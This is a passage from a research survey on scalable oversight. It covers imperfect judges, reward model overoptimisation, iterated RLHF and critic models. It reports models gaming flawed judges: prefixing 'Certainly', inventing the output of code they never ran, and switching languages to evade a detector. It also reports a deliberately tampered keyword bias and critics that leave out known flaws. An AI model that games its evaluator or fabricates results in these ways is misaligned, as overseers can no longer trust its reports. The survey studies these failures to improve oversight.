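The theory assumes that a linear model fits the data and that each round discards all earlier data, including the real data. The judge must also have both a lower and an upper limit on the values it accepts. Yi and colleagues prove that if the judge rejects only values above some limit, the estimate never settles and reaches ever lower values.

### Beyond linear regression

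Yi and colleagues also tested the idea on handwritten digits. Their generator started with 500 real images, and the judge was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each round, the judge picked the most realistic 10% of the generated images of each digit, and the generator trained on those. With a judge trained on 60,000 real images, the generator improved quickly and then levelled off. Its best score after 40 rounds was 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on the 60,000 images scored 17.56. With weaker judges, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. When the generator started with all 60,000 images, filtering didn't improve it but did prevent the severe decline that occurred without a judge. The gains seem to have come from information about real digits that the judge had and the generator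 lacked.

A second measure, of how well the generator accounts for real test images, improved for 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, even as the digits kept looking sharper. Yi and colleagues explain that the judge rewarded realism and rejected too many of the digits that were harder to generate. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) study this kind of narrowing in theory in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. Selecting with one fixed reward tends to concentrate a model on a few high-scoring outputs. They prove that, under certain conditions, selecting with several different rewards keeps the outputs spread across the regions that score highly under each reward. However, this wouldn't correct a mistake that all the rewards share.

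The evidence from language is more limited. Yi and colleagues had a 135-million-parameter model write news summaries for 15 rounds, and its scores rose and then stabilised. The judge compared each summary with a human-written reference, so it effectively had the ground truth, and the experiment can't show what a biased judge would do. Yi and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be no single true model of language to converge to.

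A simpler argument applies to any kind of output. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) defines a judge's blind-spot rate as the share of the generator's real errors that the judge accepts. Training on the judge's verdicts removes only the errors the judge can detect. Suppose a model gets 40 answers in 100 wrong and the judge catches 30 of them, a blind-spot rate of 25%. If training removes exactly those 30, the model is much better, but the unchanged judge misses all ten remaining errors and is now useless for oversight.

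### Random mistakes

Filtering is a gentle use of a judge. Reinforcement learning pushes the generator harder towards whatever the judge accepts, but it can tolerate many mistakes if they are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the answer is right. Let TPR be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and FPR the share of wrong answers it accepts, and let $J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$. If $r^\star$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

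$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid r^\star]=\mathrm{FPR}+J\,r^\star$$

The usual training methods compare each answer with others to the same question. The constant FPR then cancels, which leaves the correct signal multiplied by $J$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this to derive how the share $p$ of wrong answers changes during training:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

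Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the reward. If $J$ is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. If $J$ is zero, the share stays the same on average, and if $J$ is negative, it rises towards one. A judge that accepts 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.4, so in theory training with it reaches the same result as training with a perfect judge, only more slowly. Rad and colleagues saw the predicted switch at $J=0$ when they trained a 3B Qwen model on programming tasks with artificial noise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also reports high tolerance for judging mistakes. In single runs on programming tasks, the average test reward peaked at 0.869 when the rate of each kind of mistake was 30%, compared with 0.892 when it was 5%.

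The theory is too optimistic for some models and training methods. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, a rate that also gives a $J$ of 0.4. They add that random mistakes can lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a KL penalty.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

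A mistake is systematic if it depends on something about the question or answer other than whether the answer is correct, such as a keyword, so the generator can learn to trigger or avoid it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared systematic and random mistakes on a task with a perfect checker, adding and subtracting three to six long decimal numbers. They corrupted the checker's verdicts in controlled ways and trained two base models against each version of the checker for 500 steps. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

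| Judge | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Makes no mistakes | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
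| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe the two random cases and the format rule as delays, meaning that training is slower but ends at a similar level. This matches Qwen's results well, but OLMo was still 13 points short after training with random rejections. Even a judge that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Both models still learned the arithmetic, Qwen by switching to Chinese and OLMo by inserting repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

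Accepting wrong answers did far more damage. When near misses counted as right, the judge accepted almost everything by about step 50, so the model had almost nothing to learn from and accuracy plateaued. When the word "Certainly" led the judge to accept an answer, the models mostly put it in front of an ordinary solution. When the word was "python", they learned to write code that they couldn't run and make up its output, and accuracy collapsed.

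An audit before training would have missed the danger of the "python" rule. The models rarely used the word at first, so the judge made few mistakes and its $J$ was close to 1. As they used it more often, the FPR approached 1 and $J$ fell towards zero.

To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^\star(y_i)$$

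Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and $A^\star(y_i)$ is how far an answer's true reward is above the average for its question, in standard deviations. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than average. They trained OLMo3-7B separately with 51 three-word phrases as triggers, including these four:

| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
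|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that tended to appear in good answers led to a plateau, while a phrase that tended to appear in bad answers caused a collapse if it was common at the start. With "Reason step by", which comes from the prompt, the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. When such a phrase was rarer, the model tended to drop it before it did any harm.

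The judge's total number of mistakes did not predict the damage well. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses, leaving only those above or only those below the right answer, the judge made fewer mistakes at first, but the models did worse, especially OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided range taught the models to overestimate or underestimate. This fits the linear theory, in which the eventual outcome depends on whether the accepted region is centred on the truth.

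The effect also depended on how consistently the judge made its mistake. When it accepted wrong "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the mistake, and training was close to normal.

The three outcomes also appeared in a 32B model and across three repetitions, but they depend partly on the generator. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the flaw involving that word did not harm it. But when the judge accepted near misses, the model collapsed at all but the strictest threshold, probably because it could already produce nearly right answers.

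### Mistakes in real judges

Egashira and colleagues deliberately planted mistakes in their judge, but Gupta and Joshi's survey describes similar failures in ordinary judges. One language-model judge tended to approve responses that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the generator's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

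Rule-based checkers usually make the safer kind of error, which is to reject right answers rather than accept wrong ones. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. In another comparison, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the generator worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because a judge's accuracy can change as the generator does. For example, the survey cites one fixed judge that caught 68% of wrong answers from weak generators but only 17% from strong ones.

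Systematic mistakes don't always reduce accuracy. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on programming tests that let some wrong programs through with training on stricter tests. The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but had almost no effect on accuracy on new tasks. Still, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, which a developer who looked only at average accuracy would have missed.

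Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a judge's mistakes, particularly whether the generator can find and repeat them, matters more than their frequency. They warn that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Occasional ground truth

Some ground truth can be relied on to fix a systematic mistake, unlike more training. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed judge with the perfect checker at regular intervals. Using the checker once every ten steps was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. For the "python" rule, training still collapsed at that rate, though a little more slowly, and preventing the collapse required using the checker once every two steps.

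In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The flawed judge then accepted every answer, right or wrong, so the models learned only from the steps scored by the perfect checker. The repair restored the generator's accuracy but not the judge's, which means the judge's approval could not show whether the final model's answers were correct.

Researchers may be able to use ground truth more efficiently by choosing where to apply it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models trained on their own votes, in which correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when researchers targeted the labels, but not when they assigned them at random.

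### A judge that learns from corrections

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a judge can help a generator when ground truth corrects the judge itself. The generator solves a problem in $L$ steps. If every step so far is right, it gets the next one right with probability at least $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.2$ and ten steps, it might produce a fully correct solution only once in 10 million attempts. But if a perfect judge checks each step and has the generator retry the wrong ones, it needs about five tries per step, or 50 in all.

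The judge starts out imperfect. During training, it checks the generator's steps while an expert labels them and corrects its mistakes. Balcan and colleagues assume that the class $H$ of judges the method can learn contains a perfect one. For a finite class, a simple rule is to follow the majority of the candidate judges that have made no mistakes so far. Each time the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates are eliminated, so the judge makes at most $\log_2|H|$ mistakes. With 1,000 candidates, it makes at most nine.

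Their main theorem converts such limits into a guarantee for new problems. Suppose the judge can accept at most $M_s$ wrong steps and reject at most $M_c$ right ones over the whole of training. Then, with high probability, training produces a system that gives a wrong solution to at most a share

$$\varepsilon_s=\frac{\varepsilon M_s}{M_s+M_c}$$

of new problems, where the developer can make $\varepsilon$ as small as desired by using more problems and more expert labels. On some other problems, the system answers "I don't know".

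This result avoids the ceiling set by a fixed judge because it assumes that the class contains a perfect judge and that an expert who is always right supplies the corrections that lead to it. Yi and colleagues' judge receives no corrections, so its bias doesn't change. An expert who is always right is the hardest part to supply in scalable oversight, but Balcan and colleagues offer a substitute for problems with only a few correct solutions. If a developer has all of those solutions in advance, a program can label a step by checking whether it matches one of them.

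The theorem covers at most one round. The generator never trains on the verified solutions, and all of the gain comes from retrying steps when the system is in use. The limit on the judge's mistakes holds for any sequence of solutions, so it should still hold if the generator changes, as long as the expert keeps labelling.

Balcan and colleagues also prove that the judge sometimes has to learn from the consequences of its own mistakes. In their example, rejecting a correct step can cause the generator to keep proposing one particular wrong step. This never appears in records of the generator working with a perfect judge, because such a judge never rejects a correct step. A judge trained only on those records must either reject many correct steps or accept wrong ones far more often than a judge trained on its own interactions with the generator.

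## Reward models retrained after every round

In iterated RLHF, developers retrain the reward model between rounds to try to correct its mistakes. They use new comparisons of the current generator's answers, including those that exploited the old reward model. How much this helps depends on how quickly training against a single reward model goes wrong.

### Overoptimisation against one reward model

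Collecting enough human judgements to measure this would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its preferences between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised GPT-3 generators against the smaller models. The smaller model's score is the proxy score, and the 6-billion-parameter model's score counts as the true score.

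They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the generator writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks its favourite, without any change to the generator's weights. The other method was reinforcement learning. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, the true score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

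The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast the true score rises at first, and $b$ measures how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain.

Take best-of-$n$ selection with $a=1$ and $b=0.1$. The true score peaks at $d=a/2b=5$, where it is 2.5, and is back at zero by $d=10$. If retraining the reward model halves $b$, the peak moves to $d=10$ and the score there is 5. The amount of optimisation that used to wipe out the whole gain is now the best place to stop. (The numbers are only for easy arithmetic. Reaching $d=5$ would mean choosing from about 200 billion answers, and Gao and colleagues' largest test, with 60,000 answers, reached about 3.2.)

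In reinforcement learning, the score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, where it equals $b\,d$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the peak score is 1.4, at $d=2.7$. Halving $b$ raises the peak score to 5.0, at $d=20$, so a modest improvement in the reward model can raise the peak score substantially.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute $b$ mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and fresh comparisons should fix that part of the problem.

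The rise and fall is better supported than the exact formulas. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. They concede that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the true score. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about equally well, so those results don't show which form is right.

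### What the formula predicts for repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues also worked out what retraining should add. They assumed that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the final true score is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

Retraining therefore adds $b\,d\log k$ to the score. In the example with $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, a single round to $d=2.7$ scores 1.4, and four shorter rounds covering the same total distance score 3.2. If each of the four rounds runs to its own peak, the total is 5.4, exactly four times the single-round score.

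Under these assumptions, the gains never fade as rounds are added. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down after some number of rounds, but left the experiment to others.

### Four rounds with fresh labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran that experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their generator had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A separate reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. In each of four rounds, the current generator wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter model labelled the pairs. The researchers trained a new reward model on the labels, then trained the generator against it for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They ran nearly every setting with eight random seeds and one setting with four.

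They compared several answers to three design questions:

| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the reward model | The latest round's, all rounds' pooled, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Pooling is best |
| Which reward model scores the answers | The latest, a combination of all rounds' scores, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
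| Where the generator restarts | The original model, the previous round's generator, or a blend | The original model is most robust |

Iteration reduced overoptimisation. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar divergences under all three ways of choosing comparisons, provided the generator restarted from the original model.

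Pooling's advantage was largest at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Some of it may come from having more data, since pooling gave the final reward model four times as many comparisons as the other two options. But fresh comparisons help even without more data. The reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons did far better than the first round's, which had the same number.

### Several reward models instead of one

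An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores for each answer are combined. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, each with different random starting weights for the scoring layer and a different order of examples. They tried three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average, which penalises disagreement between the models.

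Suppose five models score two answers as follows, and the multiple is one half:

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |

One model badly overrates answer B. B still has the higher average score, so a generator could exploit that single model, but A scores higher under the other two rules.

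Coste and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement, then used best-of-$n$ selection. Averaging the reward models' scores still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it entirely also took a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final true score.

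An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members share. Wolf and colleagues' ensembles were more varied in one respect, because each member came from a different round and had learned from a different generator's answers. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, using either the average or the lowest score improved results substantially and came close to pooling the data.

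### Where the generator restarts

Gao and colleagues' formula describes a generator that continues from where it stopped, which was the worst option in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. That generator overoptimised in the early rounds and never recovered. Its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. A generator that used the same method of sampling comparisons but restarted from the original model improved every round.

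Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final generator weights. Results improved steadily, particularly with the larger reward model, but runs that had already gone badly wrong did not recover. Restarting from the original model discards the previous generator and keeps what the reward model has learned about that generator's failures. However, the generator has to relearn the same things each round, which limits how far it can be optimized.

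There is a theoretical reason for caution about continuing, even when the judgements are perfect. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse a relative of DPO in which the generator supplies the answers for comparison and can also become the next round's reference model, the one from which the KL penalty measures distance. If $P_{ij}$ is the true probability that people prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$, and the generator fills both roles completely, its probabilities change as

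$$\pi_{t+1}(i)\;\propto\;\pi_t(i)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j P_{ij}\,\pi_t(j)\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the reference model.

Suppose there are two answers, and 60% of people prefer the first. With $\beta=0.1$, each round multiplies the odds of the first answer by $e$, about 2.7. If both answers start with a probability of 50%, the first rises to 73%, then 88%, then 95%, leaving 5% for the answer that 40% of people prefer. If the reference model stays fixed instead, the first answer remains at 73% however many rounds follow.

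Chen and colleagues prove that some settings lead to this kind of collapse in variety. If preferences are circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the generator can also swing between answers indefinitely. They identify other settings that guarantee stability, so the problem comes from aggressive updating rather than repetition itself.

### Why the gains fade

Wolf and colleagues found that most methods improved little after the third round, because the proxy and true scores were by then closer together and there was less to correct. Every design still showed some overoptimisation after four rounds. Even where the average scores were close, the distribution of proxy scores diverged from that of true scores as the generator moved further from its starting point.

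Part of the slowdown may come from the declining value of extra comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter stand-in and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also derived a limit for a simplified setting in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. If $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

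$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

For small $K$, this limit grows in proportion to $\sqrt K$, which Gao and colleagues call $d$. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, only more comparisons can raise the limit, and only very slowly. In the experiments, the peak true score rose almost exactly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$.

With pooled data, $M$ would grow from 1,000 to 4,000 over the four rounds of Wolf and colleagues' loop. If the same rule held there, about 51% of the improvement after the first round would come in the second, 29% in the third and 20% in the fourth. This estimate is incomplete because all of Aouad and colleagues' comparisons came from one unchanging generator. Fresh comparisons from a changing generator should help more than additional comparisons from an unchanging one.

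A reward model can also be too small to use its corrections. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) simulated a generator searching for a single best point in a ten-dimensional space. The reward model was a small neural network trained on the 50 most recent points, all correctly labeled. The generator first approached the best point, then drifted away. A larger reward model substantially improved the outcome.

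The generator's answers become the reward model's next training data, so exploiting a flaw also changes what the reward model learns. Gauthier and colleagues trace the drift to this influence, which ordinary training ignores. To correct for it, they lower the reward for answers that the reward model seems to overrate. When they have no true labels, they use the change in an answer's score at the last retraining. If the score fell, the reward model was probably overrating the answer.

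In a test with a 1-billion-parameter language model, another model compared two versions of the method with standard iterated training. The version with estimated corrections won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. The version that used true labels for the correction won 440 and lost 256, though it had access to more ground truth than the standard method.

There is also no general guarantee that repeated retraining converges. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if retraining it on the answers of a generator optimised against it produces the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees convergence to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the generator's answers. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, because a slight change in reward can make a very different strategy the best one.

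### What changes when the loop supplies its own labels

Wolf and colleagues' loop relies on outside labels. The stand-in, which is about 17 times the size of the generator, provides 1,000 new ones every round. The experiment shows that a small reward model can keep up with a changing generator when a much stronger judge is available each round, but such a judge may not be available in scalable oversight.

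The usual reward-model loss shows what would happen if the previous reward model supplied the labels instead. If the reward model gives a probability $P$ that answer A is better than answer B, and a share $L$ of the labels favour A, a training step changes A's lead over B in reward in proportion to $L-P$. For example, A might exploit the reward model, which gives it a 70% chance of being better, although people would choose it only 20% of the time.

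| Source of the labels | $L$ | $L-P$ | Effect on A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, or an accurate stand-in | 0.2 | −0.5 | Shrinks |
| The reward model's own probabilities | 0.7 | 0 | None |
| The reward model's own yes-or-no verdicts | 1.0 | +0.3 | Grows |

Only the outside labels correct the mistake, while the reward model's own verdicts sharpen it.

Researchers who train a reward model on its own labels try to get around this by selecting which labels to use. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) warns that training on all of a model's own labels leaves its performance unchanged, so it keeps only high-confidence labels. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) starts from a small set of human labels and retrains the model on its confident predictions, stopping once training converges or no more data pass the filter. This can help when confident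 labels are mostly right and what the model learns from them carries over to harder cases.

Filtering by confidence is riskier once a generator has trained against the reward model. Training pushes the generator toward answers with very high scores, so its exploits are likely to be among the answers labeled with the most confidence. *GRAM-R²* (2025) identifies the spread of labeling errors from one round to the next as a main challenge of self-training. *ConsistRM* (2026) tries to make labels more reliable by combining each current label with an average of labels from earlier rounds, but averaging doesn't remove systematic mistakes. Without outside labels, repeated retraining is therefore likely to lead to the same result as training against a fixed, biased judge.

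### A bias that comes with better answers

Fresh labels from a sound judge can also fail to correct a training loop, because a comparison records which answer is better but not why. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a generator, Qwen2.5-7B, to exploit this gap. When a prompt contained "can you", it gave either a good answer that repeatedly mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't.

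GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst formed a training pair. In 41% of pairs only the preferred answer contained the keyword, while in 0.1% only the rejected one did. The reward model learned to favour the keyword along with quality. After reinforcement learning, the share of the generator's answers that contained the keyword rose from 19% to 100%. Yet when two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 itself chose the one without the keyword 79% of the time.

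Hahm and colleagues then tried five rounds of iterated RLHF. They pooled all the comparisons and restarted the generator from the initial model each time, the two practices that had worked best for Wolf and colleagues. For each new round, they had GPT-4.1 rank the best current generator's answers to 2,560 new prompts and added these rankings to the pool.

In each of the first three rounds the bias grew quickly towards 100%. It grew more slowly in the fourth and was largely suppressed in the fifth, but the generator's win rate against the initial model also rose more slowly in that round. The training pairs show why the loop took so long:

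| Keyword appears in | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer only | 41.2% | 22.5% | 16.9% |
| Both answers | 3.1% | 49.7% | 64.5% |
| Neither answer | 55.6% | 27.8% | 18.6% |
| Rejected answer only | 0.12% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

Once the generator used the keyword almost everywhere, most new pairs had it on both sides and so did little to reward it. The older pairs that rewarded it became a smaller share of the data but remained in it. Multiplying the shares by the size of the dataset gives about 2,100 pairs that rewarded the keyword in the first round and 2,600 in the fifth. The number that penalised it stayed at about six.

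The loop therefore diluted the bias without training the reward model to treat it as a fault, and only after the bias had come to dominate the generator's answers. GPT-4.1's preference between otherwise similar answers could have corrected the reward model, but the generator almost never produced a pair that would have revealed that preference. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between the keyword and quality, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. When they used best-of-$n$ selection, a weaker link also led to a growing bias.

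## Critics trained to explain what is wrong

A critic puts into words the reason that a preference label leaves out, and a person or a weaker model can then check it.

### What a critique adds to a score

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from programming. A user asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, and OpenAI's critic pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A reader who had missed this can confirm it in seconds, because "/safedir2" begins with "/safedir". If the critic had only given the code a score, such as 3 out of 10, the reader would have had to search the whole program for the bug.

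The benefit depends on how well the reader can reject false objections. Suppose a critic alleges one error in every proof it reads, and in wrong proofs the alleged error is real 70% of the time. A reader who believes 90% of real errors and 10% of invented ones will reject 66% of the wrong proofs and 10% of the right ones. If the reader instead believes half of the invented errors, they will reject 78% of the wrong proofs and 50% of the right ones. This reader catches more wrong proofs but is a much worse judge overall, because the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong proofs, the $J$ that governs training with a noisy judge, falls from 0.56 to 0.28.

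### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran the first large experiment of this kind in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They fine-tuned language models at OpenAI on human demonstrations of several tasks at once. The models learned to summarise what a passage says about a given topic, judge whether a summary has a flaw, and describe a flaw.

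Contractors then looked for flaws in new summaries, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the best model. Those with help found about 50% more flaws. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for contractors working alone.

Some of the extra flaws could have been trivial or imaginary, so Saunders and colleagues also had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Contractors found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The people who wrote these summaries judged 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the help did not noticeably lower the quality of the criticisms.

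Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their summaries were also harder to criticise. The share of summaries in which contractors found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the best. The critics improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticise, and OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that scale improved critique-writing more than summary-writing. This is encouraging for oversight, but the models had only imitated human examples, and Saunders and colleagues did not know whether the trend would hold if both the generator and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

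They also asked whether a model can explain all the flaws it can detect. To put the three abilities on one scale, they had the model write two answers to each question and measured the quality of the answer chosen in each of three ways:

| Ability | How the answer is chosen |
|---|---|
| Generation (G) | At random |
| Discrimination (D) | The model gives it the lower probability of having a flaw |
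| Critique (C) | A person finds the model's critique of it less damaging |

If the chosen answers are perfect 50% of the time under G, 60% under D and 56% under C, the model's critiques convey only part of what it can detect. On summaries, D outperformed C by about the same amount at every model size. The same network performed all three tasks, so the difference can't come from a better-informed judge. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques, and a person relying on those critiques would never see it.

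D was also ahead on logic puzzles, but C was ahead on addition and reading-comprehension questions. Part of D's lead on summaries may come from cues other than the flaws themselves. For example, the model could have recognised a careless contractor's writing style and predicted a flaw without knowing what it was.

### Training on planted bugs

Saunders and colleagues' critics learned from examples written by people, which limited them to flaws that people had noticed. CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues trained from a GPT-4 model, learned by reinforcement learning. That method requires a way to tell good critiques from bad ones, which is difficult if the people ranking the critiques can't find the bugs themselves.

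McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. They knew where the bug was, so they could easily see which critiques had found it. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse.

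The process also included a slow, human-run version of the training loop. Contractors had to check that an existing critic missed each planted bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues updated that critic twice during the project, so an early CriticGPT tended to miss many of the later bugs.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, and more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues estimate that an ordinary ChatGPT model would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch planted bugs as often as CriticGPT did.

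CriticGPT also invented more problems than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. To control this balance, McAleese and colleagues sampled 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

$$r+\lambda n$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages the critique objects to, and $\lambda$ sets the bonus for each objection. Take a critique with a score of 2.0 and two objections, and another with a score of 1.6 and five. The short one wins if $\lambda=0.1$, by 2.2 to 2.1, and the long one wins if $\lambda=0.2$, by 2.6 to 2.4.

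Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques balanced comprehensiveness against invented problems better than CriticGPT did at any setting of $\lambda$. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own. Nobody knows which balance would train the best generator. Finding out would require a separate round of RLHF for each setting, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive.

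In a test beyond code, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of answers first rated "flawless". The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, but it does show that critiques can help find errors already in the training data.

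McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better generator, but did not train one to test this. They warn that critics could introduce consistent biases into the labels, which might make the generator worse.

### Critiquing the critique

If a critique is easier to check than an answer, then a critique of that critique might be easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* tests this idea, which would let people supervise a stronger model by reading only the top of a chain of critiques. (Meta-verification, in which a model checks a proof checker's objections, applies a similar idea in training.)

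Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, recruited 32 graduates to work on multiple-choice exam questions, 64 per task. At the first level, a person answers the question. At the second, someone else reads two answers, criticises them and gives a final answer. At the third, another person does the same with two critiques, and can also see the original answers.

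Each level takes more work than the one before, so accuracy should rise even if critiquing has no special advantage. A critique of a critique involves two answers, two critiques and a final judgement, so Wen and colleagues count it as equal in effort to five separate answers. They compared it with a majority vote among five answers and a majority vote among three critiques. The last column below shows the better of the two votes.

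| Task | Answer | Critique | Critique of critique | Best vote for equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
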